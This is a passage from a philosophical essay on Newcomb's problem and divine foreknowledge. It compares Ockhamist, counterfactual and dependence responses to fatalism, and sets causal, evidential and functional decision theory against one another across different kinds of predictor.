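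EDT has a different difficulty if you are certain that you will take one box. Its value for taking both boxes depends on how likely the million is given that you take both. That conditional probability is usually defined by dividing by the probability that you will take both, which is zero here, so EDT gives no value for the option you have ruled out. Followers of EDT can avoid this by keeping some doubt about what they will do. They can also treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division, as Hájek has urged on other grounds. EDT can then compare the two options even for someone who is certain which one they will take.

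## Can a past prediction depend on a present choice?

According to premise 2 of the telephone argument, nobody can do anything about the past. Two-boxers rely on a similar idea when they point out that the million is either already in the closed box or not. In both debates, the main reply has been that a past forecast can still depend on the choice it forecasts.

### Hard and soft facts

Suppose Paul correctly believed yesterday that the sun would rise tomorrow. This fact is partly about tomorrow, because Paul was correct only if the sun does rise. William of Ockham noticed that some statements, like this one, are about the past or present only in their wording. Philosophers now call the facts they express soft facts. Hard facts are wholly about the past, such as the fact that Paul mowed his lawn in 1981. Ockham held that only hard facts have the necessity of the past. If God's belief yesterday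 that you would answer the phone is a soft fact, premise 2 doesn't apply to it, and step 3 doesn't follow.

Marilyn Adams revived this answer in 1967, proposing that a fact about the past is soft if it could not be true unless the future turned out a certain way. God's infallible beliefs about your future acts are soft by this test, but so is every other fact about the past. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Jack's having sat down yesterday entails that he won't sit down for the first time tomorrow, yet his sitting is as hard as a fact can be. During the 1980s, other philosophers proposed increasingly elaborate definitions, which moved further from the simple idea they were meant to capture.

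Plantinga's *On Ockham's Way Out* (1986) tried to do without a general test for hard facts. He argued that we can recognize some clear cases, and that a fact logically equivalent to one that isn't hard can't be hard either. Suppose God exists necessarily and could not be ignorant or mistaken. Then "God believed eighty years ago that Paul will mow in 1999" is true in exactly the same possible circumstances as "It was true eighty years ago that Paul will mow in 1999". The second is plainly not a hard fact about the past, so neither is the first.

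A fatalist can use the same equivalence to argue that if God's belief is a hard fact, then so is the truth about Paul's mowing, however odd that sounds. And a belief someone held last week does seem as firmly past as an explosion last week. Fischer argued in 1983 that God's belief could be soft only if the same state of God's mind would have counted as a different belief, or as no belief, had Jones acted differently. Some philosophers have described God's mind in ways that might allow this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds these descriptions hard to motivate except as a way to escape fatalism. The fatalist could also restate the argument for an infallible being with ordinary beliefs.

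Ockham's distinction also doesn't help someone facing a fallible machine. Plantinga points out that if God were always right but could have been wrong, God's belief that Paul will mow would not entail that Paul will mow, and we would have no reason to deny that the belief is a hard fact. Likewise, the card from a machine that is right 999 times in 1,000 doesn't entail your choice, so the card is a hard fact, and a one-boxer cannot treat it as partly about the future.

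### Power over the past without changing it

Pike argued that to be free not to mow, Jones would need an impossible power over what God believed. Plantinga thought Jones needed only a weaker power, which philosophers call counterfactual power over the past. Jones has this power if he can do something such that, if he did it, God would never have held the belief that God in fact held.

This isn't a power to change the past. To change it, Jones would have to make it true before he acted that God had held the belief, and true afterwards that God had never held it, which is a contradiction. Plantinga adds that nobody can change the future in this sense either. Suppose Paul is going to walk out of the door at 9:21 but has the power to stay. If he used that power, he wouldn't be changing the future, because it would never have been true that he was going to walk out.

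Counterfactual power also doesn't require Jones to cause God's belief. Many things would have been different if you had acted differently, even though your act doesn't cause them. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and Dependence* (Cyr and Law 2020) discusses Fischer's example of an old sailor who has called the weather service at 9 every morning for forty years. He sails at noon if the forecast is fair and never sails if it is bad. Today it was bad, and he stayed ashore. Plausibly, if he had sailed at noon, he would have heard a better forecast at 9. A statement that the past would have been different if a later act had been different is called a backtracking counterfactual. This one may be true even though nothing the sailor does at noon affects what he heard at 9.

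Whether the sailor *could* have sailed is another matter, and Cyr and Law distinguish two versions of the fixity of the past that bear on it:

- **The counterfactual version:** you can do something only if the past would have been the same had you done it.
- **The possible-world version:** you can do something only if there is a possible world, a complete way things might have gone, in which you do it after exactly the same past.

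If the backtracking statement is true, the sailor fails the first condition but passes the second, because he could conceivably have acted out of character and sailed into the storm. But if God is infallible, there is no possible world in which God believes that Jones will mow and Jones does not mow. The fatalist can therefore use the possible-world version and ignore the sailor example.

In Newcomb's problem, the possible-world version doesn't help two-boxers, because they need a claim about what the closed box *would* contain if you chose differently.

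Plantinga's example makes the two problems more alike. A colony of ants moved into Paul's yard last Saturday, and mowing the lawn this afternoon would destroy it. God wants the colony preserved. He knows that Paul will not mow, and would have kept the ants away if he had foreseen otherwise. Plantinga holds that Paul can mow, and that if he did, the ants would never have moved in. The ants correspond to the money in the closed box. Both are ordinary physical things, whereas God's beliefs may be a peculiar kind of fact. Anyone who agrees with Plantinga about Paul accepts that part of the physical past could have been different if someone had acted differently today.

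### The dependence solution

If you hadn't answered the phone, God would not have believed that you would. It is also true that if God had believed you wouldn't answer, you wouldn't have. Since the counterfactual connection runs in both directions, it can't by itself establish whether the act explains the belief or the belief explains the act. The early Christian theologian Origen held that "because something is going to take place it is known by God", and denied that things happen because God knows they will. Trenton Merricks revived this idea in 2009, and it became the basis of the dependence solution, on which God's past belief isn't fixed for you because your later act explains it.

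Swenson (2016), in *Ability, Foreknowledge, and Explanatory Dependence*, argues that the solution needs explanatory dependence. He wants foreknowledge to leave people free while determinism does not. Counterfactual dependence doesn't distinguish the two, because in a deterministic world it may be true that if you had acted differently, the past would have been different all the way back to the beginning. Your choices don't explain the first state of the universe, but they plausibly explain what God believed about them. The proposition that Jones sits is true because he sits, and God believes it because it is true. So God believes it because Jones sits.

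Swenson doesn't think this "because" has to be causal. A set whose only member is Socrates exists because Socrates does, but Socrates doesn't cause it to exist. God presumably believes that the number 2 exists because it does, although numbers don't cause anything. But Ryan Wasserman, who also defends a version of the solution, concluded in 2021 that causal dependence is the best model. The disagreement matters for the two-box problem.

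Swenson then revises the principle of the fixity of the past. On his version, you can do something only if there is a possible world in which you do it and every past fact that your choice does not explain stays the same. Andrew Law extends this beyond the past and calls his principle the fixity of the independent. *Freedom and Explanation*, a dissertation defending the principle, gives a rough version: if your current behavior in no way explains a fact, you have no control over that fact now. This explains why the past ordinarily seems fixed. Nothing you do now explains why the milk spilled this morning, so you have no control now over whether it spilled. God's past beliefs about your choices would be a rare exception, because your choices would explain them.

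Fischer and Neal Tognazzini objected in 2014 that the dependence solution begs the question, because its defenders seemed to assume that Jones has a choice about whether he sits, which the fatalist denies. Cyr and Law answer this objection by arguing that the solution needs only a conditional claim. If Jones would have been free without God's foreknowledge, then that foreknowledge does not take his freedom away, because his own act explains what God believes.

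Fischer and Tognazzini's second complaint is harder to answer. They ask why it should matter what explains the past if the past is fixed because it is over. Todd and Fischer (2013), in *The Truth about Foreknowledge*, similarly find it implausible to reject the fixity of the past, and deny that Merricks's approach is fundamentally different from Ockham's. To answer them, a defender needs an independent reason to think that explanation determines what is fixed.

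In Swenson's time travel example, you believe that you are sitting in a working time machine and will travel to 1492 if and only if you push a button. You either appeared in 1492 or you didn't, so if the whole past is fixed, one of your two options is already closed. But Swenson expects that you would still feel free to push the button or not. He concludes that people think of the past as fixed only because they assume that nothing that happens later explains it.

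Law (2020), in *The Dependence Response and Explanatory Loops*, agrees with the conclusion but finds the example unconvincing. You don't know whether you appeared in 1492, so as far as you know both options are open, and you can easily mistake this for being able to choose either. Suppose you found a journal from 1492 describing a stranger with your name and face who knew who your best friend was in third grade. You might feel much less free to leave the button alone.

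Law compares two other travelers instead. Bill finds plans for a time machine in the attic, builds it in 2020, travels to 1900 and gives the plans to his great-great-grandfather, who puts them in the attic. Ted builds his machine from plans that his great-great-grandfather drew up himself. He travels to 1900 on a barren planet in a distant galaxy and is destroyed on arrival without leaving a trace. Many people feel that Bill can't refrain from pushing the button, since his arrival in 1900 is part of what led him to push it. It is much less clear that Ted can't refrain. Both arrivals are in the past, so the fixity of the past gives no reason to treat them differently. Law accounts for the difference by adding to his principle that facts that help explain your choice are fixed too, even if your choice also explains them. Bill's arrival is therefore fixed when he chooses, but Ted's is not.

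Law seems right to offer this as some reason to prefer his principle rather than as proof. It will do little to persuade anyone who has no firm opinion about time travelers or who thinks Ted is as stuck as Bill.

### Punishment before the deed

Todd tested the dependence solution with a case in which God foresees that Jones will sit down at a certain time and punishes him for it ten days in advance with ten hours in the local jail. Jones's future sitting explains why he was in jail, just as it explains why God believed he would sit. If God's belief isn't fixed for Jones, it seems that his time in jail isn't either. Todd imagines telling Jones that he still has a choice about whether he was in jail, and that if he doesn't want to have been there, he should remain standing. This advice is absurd, and Todd concludes that this kind of dependence is irrelevant to what Jones can control.

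Swenson blames the absurdity on three features of the advice. It invites Jones to stay standing because he disliked jail, but if he avoided the punishment, there would be no jail to dislike. Ten hours in jail would also affect the rest of his life and so would probably help explain his sitting, which would make the explanation circular. Someone who knows that he has been punished for sitting also knows that he will sit, so he may be unable to deliberate about whether to sit. A belief that God keeps to himself need not involve any of these problems.

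Law turns the second point into a dilemma. If Jones's time in jail helps to explain his sitting, he is in a loop like Bill's, and Law's extra clause makes him unfree, as Todd wanted. If it doesn't, the case resembles Ted's. Law imagines that God foresees the act and responds by setting off a small explosion on a distant planet, then removing every trace of it. The explosion hardly seems to stop Jones from standing. Briefly jailing someone else on that planet without leaving a trace makes no difference either, and Law sees no reason why jailing Jones in the same way should.

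The dilemma answers Todd's original case well, because a real stay in jail would leave traces. But to use it, Law has to accept that Jones might have spent time in a cell ten days ago and still be able to do something such that, if he did it, he would never have been there. Readers who cannot believe this have a reason to hold on to the fixity of the past.

In the standard Newcomb problem, the closed box is more like Ted's planet than Jones's jail, because you can't see into it and its contents don't influence your choice. If your choice explains the forecast, Law's extra clause doesn't fix the contents of the box.

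### The time traveler who isn't worried

Cyr, in *Dependence and the Freedom to Do Otherwise*, uses a time-travel story to argue against the dependence solution. Artemis asks Bernie for the combination to the lock on his time machine. Bernie is torn about whether to lie, but tells her the truth. Later she uses the combination to travel back and watches from a distance as Bernie decides. She knows what he will say only because he says it, so by the fixity of the independent her knowledge doesn't limit him. It is very important to the older Artemis that Bernie tell the truth, but she isn't worried at all. Cyr argues that she should be worried if Bernie really could lie, and that her lack of worry suggests he can't. Likewise, God has no more reason than Artemis to worry about what people will do.

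Law, in *Time Travel, Foreknowledge, and Dependence*, replies that defenders of dependence shouldn't simply deny that time travel is possible, since a prophet with an infallible crystal ball would be just as calm. Law also rejects the suggestion that Artemis should be nervous because, given everything acting on Bernie, there is only a 50 percent chance that he will tell the truth. David Lewis pointed out that your confidence in an outcome should normally match its chance, but not if you have evidence from after the event, as Artemis does. For example, if you have watched a fair coin land heads, you should be almost certain that it did, even though the chance was 50 percent.

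She can therefore be certain that Bernie will tell the truth even if he is free to lie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Law concludes that Cyr has confused what is open as far as Artemis knows with what is open to Bernie. Cyr's own comparison supports this. He likens the older Artemis to someone playing back a recording of the conversation, but we don't infer from a viewer's calm that the people recorded had no choice. If Bernie is unfree, it must be because the older Artemis's presence is already fixed, and whether it is fixed is the point in dispute.

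The encyclopedia's bank teller example shows why that point is hard to give up. The teller's alarm sends a signal back in time, and the police are already on their way because of it. It is hard to see how the teller could now leave the button alone, unless the alarm at the police station had gone off by accident, and an infallible God's beliefs can't arise that way.

### What would have been in the box?

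Decision theorists reached a similar impasse in the 1980s over what would happen if you chose differently, rather than whether you could. A standard way to judge claims about what would happen is to look at the possible world most like the actual one except that you make the other choice. "Most like" is vague, and people interpret it differently in different contexts.

Suppose you are about to take only the closed box, and it contains the million. Lewis and Terence Horgan disagreed about what you would get if you took both boxes. Lewis's usual method is to change the past as little as possible, so the million stays, the predictor turns out to be wrong, and you get $1,001,000. Horgan thought that in this problem it is more important to keep the predictor accurate. On his view, in the closest world where you take both boxes, the predictor expected it and left the closed box empty, so you get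 $1,000. Lewis granted that some contexts call for backtracking, but he denied that this one does, because the money doesn't causally depend on what you do.

Horgan tried to break the deadlock without relying on either verdict. According to Craig, Horgan argued that you are virtually certain the predictor is right, whatever you believe you will choose. So when you decide what to do, he concluded, you should ignore worlds in which the predictor is wrong. He thought two-boxers had no comparable argument. They could only repeat that you would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever is in the closed one, and that is true only if Lewis's method is right.

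Ellery Eells replied that Horgan's argument is just as circular. Eells argued that you can be certain "independently" of your choice that the predictor is right only if you think it would be right whichever way you chose, which already assumes backtracking. Horgan answered that he meant a different kind of independence. Your evidence for the predictor's accuracy is its record, and you can be confident in that record without assuming anything about how likely you are to take one box or what would happen if you chose otherwise.

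Eells also proposed his own rule, that the closest world may differ from the actual one only in ways that your act would cause. Under this rule, one-boxing would make sense only if your choice could affect the past. Horgan and Craig both objected that he had given no reason to adopt the rule.

Horgan eventually conceded that the debate was a "hopeless stalemate". A two-boxer can consistently refuse to look for a defense that doesn't use counterfactuals. Horgan was probably right to concede, because his argument has a gap even if it isn't circular. Confidence that something *is* accurate doesn't show that it *would* be accurate if you did something else. You might be virtually certain that a barometer is right, but if you pushed its needle to "fair", the rain would not stop. Horgan could reply that the predictor's record, unlike the barometer's, covers people who chose after careful thought.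 But Nozick's gene could have an equally good record among young men who thought carefully about their careers, and it still seems wrong to say that the man would have had a different father if he had played baseball.

Craig thinks that Horgan gave up too soon, and supports him with a payoff table that he credits to John Ferejohn. Its columns show whether the predictor is right or wrong, instead of which choice it predicted:

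| | The predictor is right | The predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

In this table, neither choice is better in both columns, so there is no dominance argument, and anyone confident in the predictor should take one box. But the table only restates Horgan's position. If the predictor's card already reads "one box", taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong, so your choice determines which column you are in. To compare the two choices within a single column, you have to imagine that the card changes with your choice, and a two-boxer denies that it would.

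### Craig's case for one box when the predictor is God

Craig believes that the stalemate ends if the predictor is God. His argument, which he credits to Plantinga, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If you took both boxes, God would have believed that you would.
2. If you took both boxes and God had believed that you would, God would have put nothing in the closed box.
3. So if you took both boxes, there would be nothing in the closed box.

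A parallel argument shows that if you took only the closed box, the million would be in it. Craig adds that if God cannot be wrong, even Lewis's method leads to this result. No possible world combines your taking both boxes with God's having believed that you would take one, so the past can't be exactly the same whichever you choose. Craig holds that this involves no backward causation, because your choice makes a statement about the future true and God knows every true statement.

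The argument is valid, and God's infallibility guarantees the first premise, but the second premise requires more than that. Lewis's method keeps as much of the past as possible, so a defender of two-boxing could say that if you had taken both boxes, God would have believed that you would, but put the million in anyway. God would then have broken the rules of the game without being mistaken about anything. Craig rules this out by asserting that God leaves the box empty in every world where you take both. A theist can justify that assertion by adding that God necessarily keeps his word, and the conclusion then follows.

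Even so, the conclusion doesn't force every two-boxer to change their mind, although Craig claims it does. Lewis argued for taking both boxes because the money is causally independent of your choice, and Craig insists that your choice doesn't cause God's belief. If CDT counts only causal effects in the strictest sense, the million isn't an effect of taking one box, even if it would be missing had you taken both. By avoiding backward causation, Craig gives up the simplest way to persuade a follower of CDT. If Wasserman is right that your choice causes God's belief, CDT recommends taking one box without any revision.

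CDT might reasonably take a broader view of what an act brings about. Swenson imagines someone who wants there to be more sets. This person would owe thanks to anyone who created Socrates for the set containing him, although nobody causes a set to exist. If results like this count, then so should a million dollars that God put in the box because you were going to take only that box. Nozick, who favored taking two boxes in the original problem, agreed that if the predictor actually sees what you will do, "You take only what is in the second box."

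Craig concludes that "the death of theological fatalism seems ensured", but this doesn't follow from his case for one-boxing. A fatalist can accept that if you took both boxes, God would have believed that you would. The fatalist thinks this is why you can't take both, since doing so would require a different past. Craig replies that God's belief shows only that you *won't* take both boxes, not that you can't. To defend this, he needs the dependence solution or something like it.

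### What "depends" has to mean

If the past is fixed in the sense that it would have been the same whatever you chose, you should take both boxes, because the money is part of the past. But if the predictor is infallible, a different choice would require a different past. If the past is also fixed in the fatalist's sense, you have only one option and no decision to make.

The fixity of the independent doesn't settle the matter in the same way, because it is only a principle about which facts can limit what you are able to do. To get advice from it, you have to add that the facts it leaves unfixed would vary with your choice, and decide what it takes for a fact to depend on a choice. There are four accounts of this dependence, and they give different results for a God who sees the future and a machine that scanned your brain yesterday.

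| Sense of "depends" | Does God's forecast depend on your choice? | Does the machine's forecast depend on your choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: your choice causes the forecast | Only if a choice can cause an earlier belief | No |
| Explanatory: the forecast exists because of your choice | Yes, if Origen was right | No, your earlier brain state explains the forecast |
| Evidential: your choice is evidence of the forecast | Yes | Yes |
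| Logical: the forecast and your choice cannot come apart, or both follow from the same reasoning | Yes | Only if the machine works through the same reasoning as you do |

You should take one box if the forecast depends on your choice, because the million then depends on it too. Otherwise, the dominance argument for taking both boxes applies. For EDT, dependence in the evidential sense is enough. Functional decision theory (FDT), under which you choose as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever it runs, relies on the logical sense.

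Someone who defends freedom against fatalism as Swenson does can therefore take one box when God is the predictor and both when the machine is. Suppose the machine scanned your brain last night and is right 99.9 percent of the time. Your brain state last night explains the machine's forecast and helps explain your choice this morning. Your choice explains neither the brain state nor the forecast, so both are fixed for you, and so is the money. Nozick's gene case has the same structure, and Craig grants that Nozick's original problem does too.

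Such a person could still adopt EDT and take one box against the machine, but their reason would not be their answer to fatalism. They also could not use the evidential sense of "depends" to decide what people are able to do. In a deterministic world, your choices are evidence about the first state of the universe. If that evidence were enough to stop the first state from being fixed, the principle would no longer support the view that determinism takes away the ability to do otherwise, a view Swenson wanted to keep.

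## Does it matter how the predictor knows?

God and a brain-scanning machine might have equally good records as predictors, but they know in different ways. The usual telling of Newcomb's problem leaves out how the predictor knows.

Wolpert and Benford also think the problem is underspecified, but for a different reason. They think two-boxers assume a version of the game in which the forecast is statistically independent of the choice. The statistician Radford Neal replies, in *When to take one box, when to take two*, that the predictor has no skill in this version, so there is no puzzle. Two-boxers need to claim only that your choice doesn't cause the forecast. The two can still be correlated, just as a falling barometer and a storm are.

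Neal seems right about this, so both arguments can apply to a single game. But whether your choice affects the forecast depends on how the predictor knows, and you can't use CDT without knowing that.

A causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to a direct effect, makes the question easier to answer. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* adds an equation for each variable and uses the resulting model to define the two main theories. For CDT, you imagine that something outside the diagram sets your choice, so you delete the arrows into the choice, fix it at "one box" or "both boxes", and follow the remaining arrows forward. Everything that isn't downstream of the choice stays as it was. For EDT, you delete nothing and treat the choice as something you have learned. An effect is evidence about its causes, and through them about their other effects. EDT picks the act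 a with the highest E(U | A = a), the average payoff among people who do a. CDT picks the act with the highest E(U(a)), the average payoff if something made everyone do a. Both theories use the chooser's own estimates of these averages.

| How the predictor knows | What causes what | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| It sees the choice itself | Your choice causes the forecast, which determines what is in the box | One box | One box |
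| It infers the choice from earlier facts | Earlier facts about you cause both your choice and the forecast | Both boxes | One box |
| It runs a copy of you | Your makeup causes both your choice and the copy's, and the copy's choice causes the forecast | One box, if you may be the copy and care about the real participant's money | One box |
| It decrees the choice | The decree causes both your choice and the contents of the box | Both boxes | One box |

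### Seeing the choice

Suppose the predictor has a crystal ball in which it watches you choose. Your choice then causes the forecast, and the forecast determines the money. Deleting the arrows into your choice leaves both of these links in place, so CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box.

Nozick, who also recommended one box in this case, compared such a predictor to a bystander who watches you open a box and is no more likely than the predictor to be wrong about what you did. He also noticed that the box needn't be filled before you choose. Suppose the being writes down its forecast, you choose, and then someone fills the box according to the forecast. The case for taking both boxes is as good as before, because your choice still doesn't influence the forecast. Craig reports that Lewis said everyone in the debate agrees on this point.

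J. L. Mackie objected that this defense of one-boxing requires an extreme form of backward causation, with one causal line running back from the choice to the prediction and another running forward to the box. That seems correct for a crystal ball. *Kompatybilizm teologiczny a problem Newcomba* (Kuźniar 2024) describes a clairvoyant as someone whose visions are effects of the future events they show.

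Craig thinks Mackie's objection doesn't apply to God because the link between your choice and God's knowledge is semantic, meaning that the choice makes a statement true without causing anything in the past. But this describes only the first link. God's belief then leads God to put money in a box, which looks like ordinary causation. A follower of CDT has to decide whether a semantic link followed by a causal one counts as bringing about the payment.

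It is hard to see how they could decide without already knowing which act is rational. A case Michael Dummett described in 1954 shows why. Suppose that for months, whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it turns out not to contain a bill, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would then be rational to keep saying "Click!" so as not to have been sent a bill.

Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, turn this into a Newcomb problem by charging Dummett tuppence each time he says "Click!". Whether or not there is a bill in the envelope, he saves tuppence by keeping quiet, so silence dominates. But if he pays, he gets no bills. In 1954 Dummett called the connection "quasi-causal", because he thought a cause couldn't come after its effect. By 1964 he was willing to call it backward causation. Relabelling the connection changes CDT's advice from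 silence to "Click!", although the envelopes are the same.

Price and Liu argue that a follower of CDT can settle what counts as a cause in two ways, and that both lead to trouble. The first is to use a test that has nothing to do with rational action, such as the rule that causes come before their effects. The follower must then explain why someone who wants fewer bills should care about that rule. The second is to say that "A causes B" partly means that doing A is a sensible way to get B. Then nobody can know whether saying "Click!" causes anything until they know whether it is sensible to say it, and they can't use CDT to find that out. Appealing to what would have happened otherwise doesn't help, because people who disagree about the causes will also disagree about whether there would still have been no bill if Dummett had kept quiet.

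Price and Liu support this with a comparison to chance. If a reliable crystal ball shows a fair coin landing tails, you should bet on tails. Lewis treats such cases as exceptions to his rule that your confidence should match the chance, while Ned Hall prefers to say that the chance itself is unusual. They differ mostly in wording, because both would place the same bet. In Price and Liu's view, a two-boxer resembles someone who sees the ball show tails but still accepts an even bet on heads because the coin is fair.

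The comparison works well for crystal balls and for "Click!", where nobody can find an ordinary cause, but less well where the ordinary causes are known. Price and Liu accept that people who give up smoking to avoid having a cancer gene gain nothing, because they have the gene as often as anyone else. They would follow CDT in that case. But if a predictor works from last year's library records and one-boxers do leave richer, then by the same test, taking one box today would have to count as a cause of last year's forecast. A two-boxer can answer by explaining how the records came about and how the predictor used them. Kuźniar uses Price and Liu's argument only for a predictor whose source of knowledge is unknown, which seems right.

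### Inferring the choice from earlier facts

Neal describes a predictor that someone with a lot of money and few scruples could build today. It sorts people into groups and relies on some groups containing more one-boxers than others.

Suppose that of every 1,000 people, 800 belong to a large group in which 5 percent would take one box, and 200 belong to a small group in which 55 percent would. That makes 150 one-boxers, 110 of them in the small group, and 850 two-boxers, 760 of them in the large group. If the predictor forecasts "one box" for everyone in the small group and "both boxes" for everyone in the large one, it will correctly predict about 73 percent of the one-boxers and 89 percent of the two-boxers. To make these rates equal, it can also forecast "one box" for about 14 percent of the large group, picked at random. It will then correctly predict about 77 percent of both one-boxers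 and two-boxers.

The experimenter first has to find out how many people in each group take one box. Asking them is unreliable, because people often behave differently when the money is real. Neal's experimenter instead lies to a sample of people, telling them that they are playing against a predictor with a certain accuracy and perhaps bribing others to vouch for it, and watches what they choose. If the predictor could have achieved that accuracy on their choices, the real games can begin. If not, the experimenter tells a new sample a lower accuracy, and repeats this until the predictor can achieve the announced accuracy.

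Some evidence suggests this could work. In 1992 Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions. There was no program, but Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule based on those answers that would have been right about 70 percent of the time. Neal warns that this figure is probably too high, because they chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people. Even so, a predictor only needs to be slightly better than chance for EDT and CDT to disagree.

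If the predictor is 77 percent accurate, EDT gives one-boxing an expected value of $770,000 and two-boxing $231,000. But this calculation assumes that you don't know too much about yourself. In a story by Christopher Viger and colleagues that Neal criticizes, the predictor asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the closed box is empty. Her choice gives her no further evidence about it, so under EDT, too, she should take both. The puzzle would remain if the predictor sorted people by something they don't know about themselves, such as brain volume.

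Neal thinks you should take both boxes against such a predictor. He starts with a standard example in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Nearly everyone agrees that people who enjoy smoking should smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. Many defenders of EDT agree, arguing that your desire to smoke is already evidence that you have the lesion, so smoking adds no further evidence. This argument is called the "tickle defense".

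Neal changes the story so that this defense doesn't work. Everyone in it wants to smoke and knows all the facts, and the lesion affects only how people make decisions. Those who have it tend to reason as CDT recommends, and therefore smoke. The lesion causes no distinctive craving, so your decision is the first sign of whether you have it. EDT now seems to recommend abstaining. Neal would still smoke, because abstaining doesn't remove the lesion.

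His next example is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem. The predictor makes the same forecast for every adult in Toronto. If most of them would take one box, it puts $1 million in everyone's closed box, and otherwise it leaves all of them empty. You know that the majority is 80 percent, but not which choice it favors. If you consider yourself a typical Torontonian, taking one box should make you 80 percent confident that most people take one and that your box is full. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing. But whichever choice the majority favors, two-boxers in Toronto leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so the usual objection that two-boxers end up poorer doesn't apply.

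According to Neal, the Prisoner's Dilemma has a similar structure. In his version, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each arranged a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. Each can secretly replace it with a payment of $1,000 to herself. Whatever Sue does, Alice gets $1,000 more by switching. But if Alice leaves the payment alone, that is some evidence that Sue, a similar sort of person, will do the same. Under EDT, Alice should leave it alone if doing so makes her estimate of the chance that Sue cooperates more than a tenth of a percentage point higher than switching would. Neal would switch, since Alice's choice has no effect on Sue's.

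Neal thinks you should still take both boxes when the predictor forecasts each person separately, though the causes are then harder to trace. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in diet, religion and reading. The predictor may have used library records, church membership lists or bowling scores. You don't know which, or whether reading Dante makes people more likely to take one box. Neal argues that if you knew exactly how these things linked your choice to the forecast, you would see that you should take both boxes. Since that is true of every possible set of links, you should also take both when you don't know which set is real.

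The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects that last step. Your choice stops being evidence of what is in the box once you learn about the links. He holds that choosing before you learn about them and choosing afterwards are different problems, so they can have different answers.

This reply has an awkward consequence. Suppose a genetic test would tell you whether the million is there. A follower of EDT who took the test would then take both boxes whatever the result. Suppose also that you think the million is as likely to be there as not, that you don't regard taking the test as evidence either way, and that the predictor is right 80 percent of the time. By EDT's reckoning, one-boxing without the test is worth $800,000, while taking the test and then both boxes is worth only $501,000. A follower of EDT should therefore refuse the test even if it is free. Neal thinks EDT would recommend paying for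 a similar test in the smoking case, even though you wouldn't act on the result, and he considers this irrational. Refusing free information about where the money is looks no more sensible.

That is a serious problem for EDT, but Neal's argument is weaker when he extends it from Toronto to the standard game. In Toronto, one-boxers never do better than their neighbors who take both boxes, but when the predictor forecasts each person individually, one-boxers as a group leave much richer. Neal can explain this by the kinds of people they are, and add that each of them left $1,000 behind. Someone who judges a way of deciding by how well its users do can accept both points and still take one box.

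### Running a copy of you

Neal doubts that a predictor could ever be right 99.99 percent of the time by sorting people into groups. Some people's choices might depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind, or on whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. To predict those choices, you would have to simulate the people's thoughts in detail, along with the room they are in. Nobody can do this, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person, but Neal considers what would follow if someone could make a very close one.

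Neal assumes functionalism, the view that anything that works the way a mind works has a mind. The predictor's copy of you would then be conscious. It would believe it was sitting in a room with two boxes, and nothing in its experience would reveal that it was a copy. So if you know the predictor works this way, you can't tell from your experience whether you are the original. Lewis suggested in 1979 that a replica of you would make a good predictor, but Neal says Lewis doesn't seem to have noticed that you might be the replica.

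CDT's advice now depends on who you might be. If you are the real participant, taking one box costs you $1,000. If you are the copy, taking one box makes the predictor put $1,000,000 in the real box. Suppose you want the real participant to have the money whichever of the two you are, and let c be your probability of being the copy. By CDT's reckoning, the expected gain from taking one box instead of both is

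c × 1,000,000 − (1 − c) × 1,000.

This is positive when c exceeds 1,000/1,001,000, or about 0.1 percent. Neal sets c at one half, which makes one-boxing better by $499,500. EDT also recommends one-boxing. Neal concludes that the strong intuition for one-boxing against a nearly perfect predictor is no objection to CDT, because CDT also recommends one-boxing when the predictor is built in the only way possible.

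The argument depends on debatable assumptions about what a simulated copy would care about and whether it would be conscious. A copy that cared only about itself would gain nothing from the real participant's money. You would then choose as if you were real, since your choice wouldn't matter to you otherwise, and CDT would recommend taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in a being that can't be sure it isn't the real participant. If you think a simulation wouldn't be conscious, you know you aren't one, so c is zero. Neal agrees that the predictor would then be no different from one that sorts people into groups. CDT's advice about an ordinary sum of money therefore depends, strangely, on a theory of consciousness.

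Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, avoids this difficulty. Two calculators that multiply 7 by 8 will both display 56 because they are doing the same calculation, although neither affects the other. FDT likewise treats a decision as the output of a procedure that may run in more than one place. You ask which output would have the best results, given that every run of the procedure will produce it. If the output is "one box", the copy takes one box and you find the million. If it is "both boxes", you find $1,000. In a causal diagram, CDT sets your choice, whereas FDT sets the result of the reasoning that you and the copy share. Under FDT, you should take one box even if you are certain that you are the original, and it doesn't matter whether the copy is conscious.

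FDT agrees with CDT about the lesion, since a lesion doesn't carry out your reasoning. FDT's recommendation is less clear for Neal's group-sorting predictor. Library records don't carry out your reasoning either, but the predictor also used the choices of earlier players, some of whom may have reasoned much as you do.

Neal questions whether you should think of yourself and your copies as bound to make the same choice. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations of you, each with its own random events, and goes by the majority. Your best strategy is to take one box with a probability of about 99.983 percent, which is worth eight cents more on average than always taking one. If you and the three simulated copies had to make the same choice, randomizing would gain nothing. But this isn't much of a problem for FDT, because a procedure can output a probability, and choosing the best probability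 for all four to use gives the same figure.

FDT has more serious problems. If your procedure produces "both boxes", the statement that it produces "one box" is mathematically false, like the statement that 7 × 8 is 54. To apply FDT, you have to work out what would happen if that false statement were true, and nobody has an accepted method for doing this. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that this part of the theory was unfinished. It is also unclear when two processes count as running the same procedure. A million dollars could depend on whether a person who reasons exactly as you do until the final step counts.

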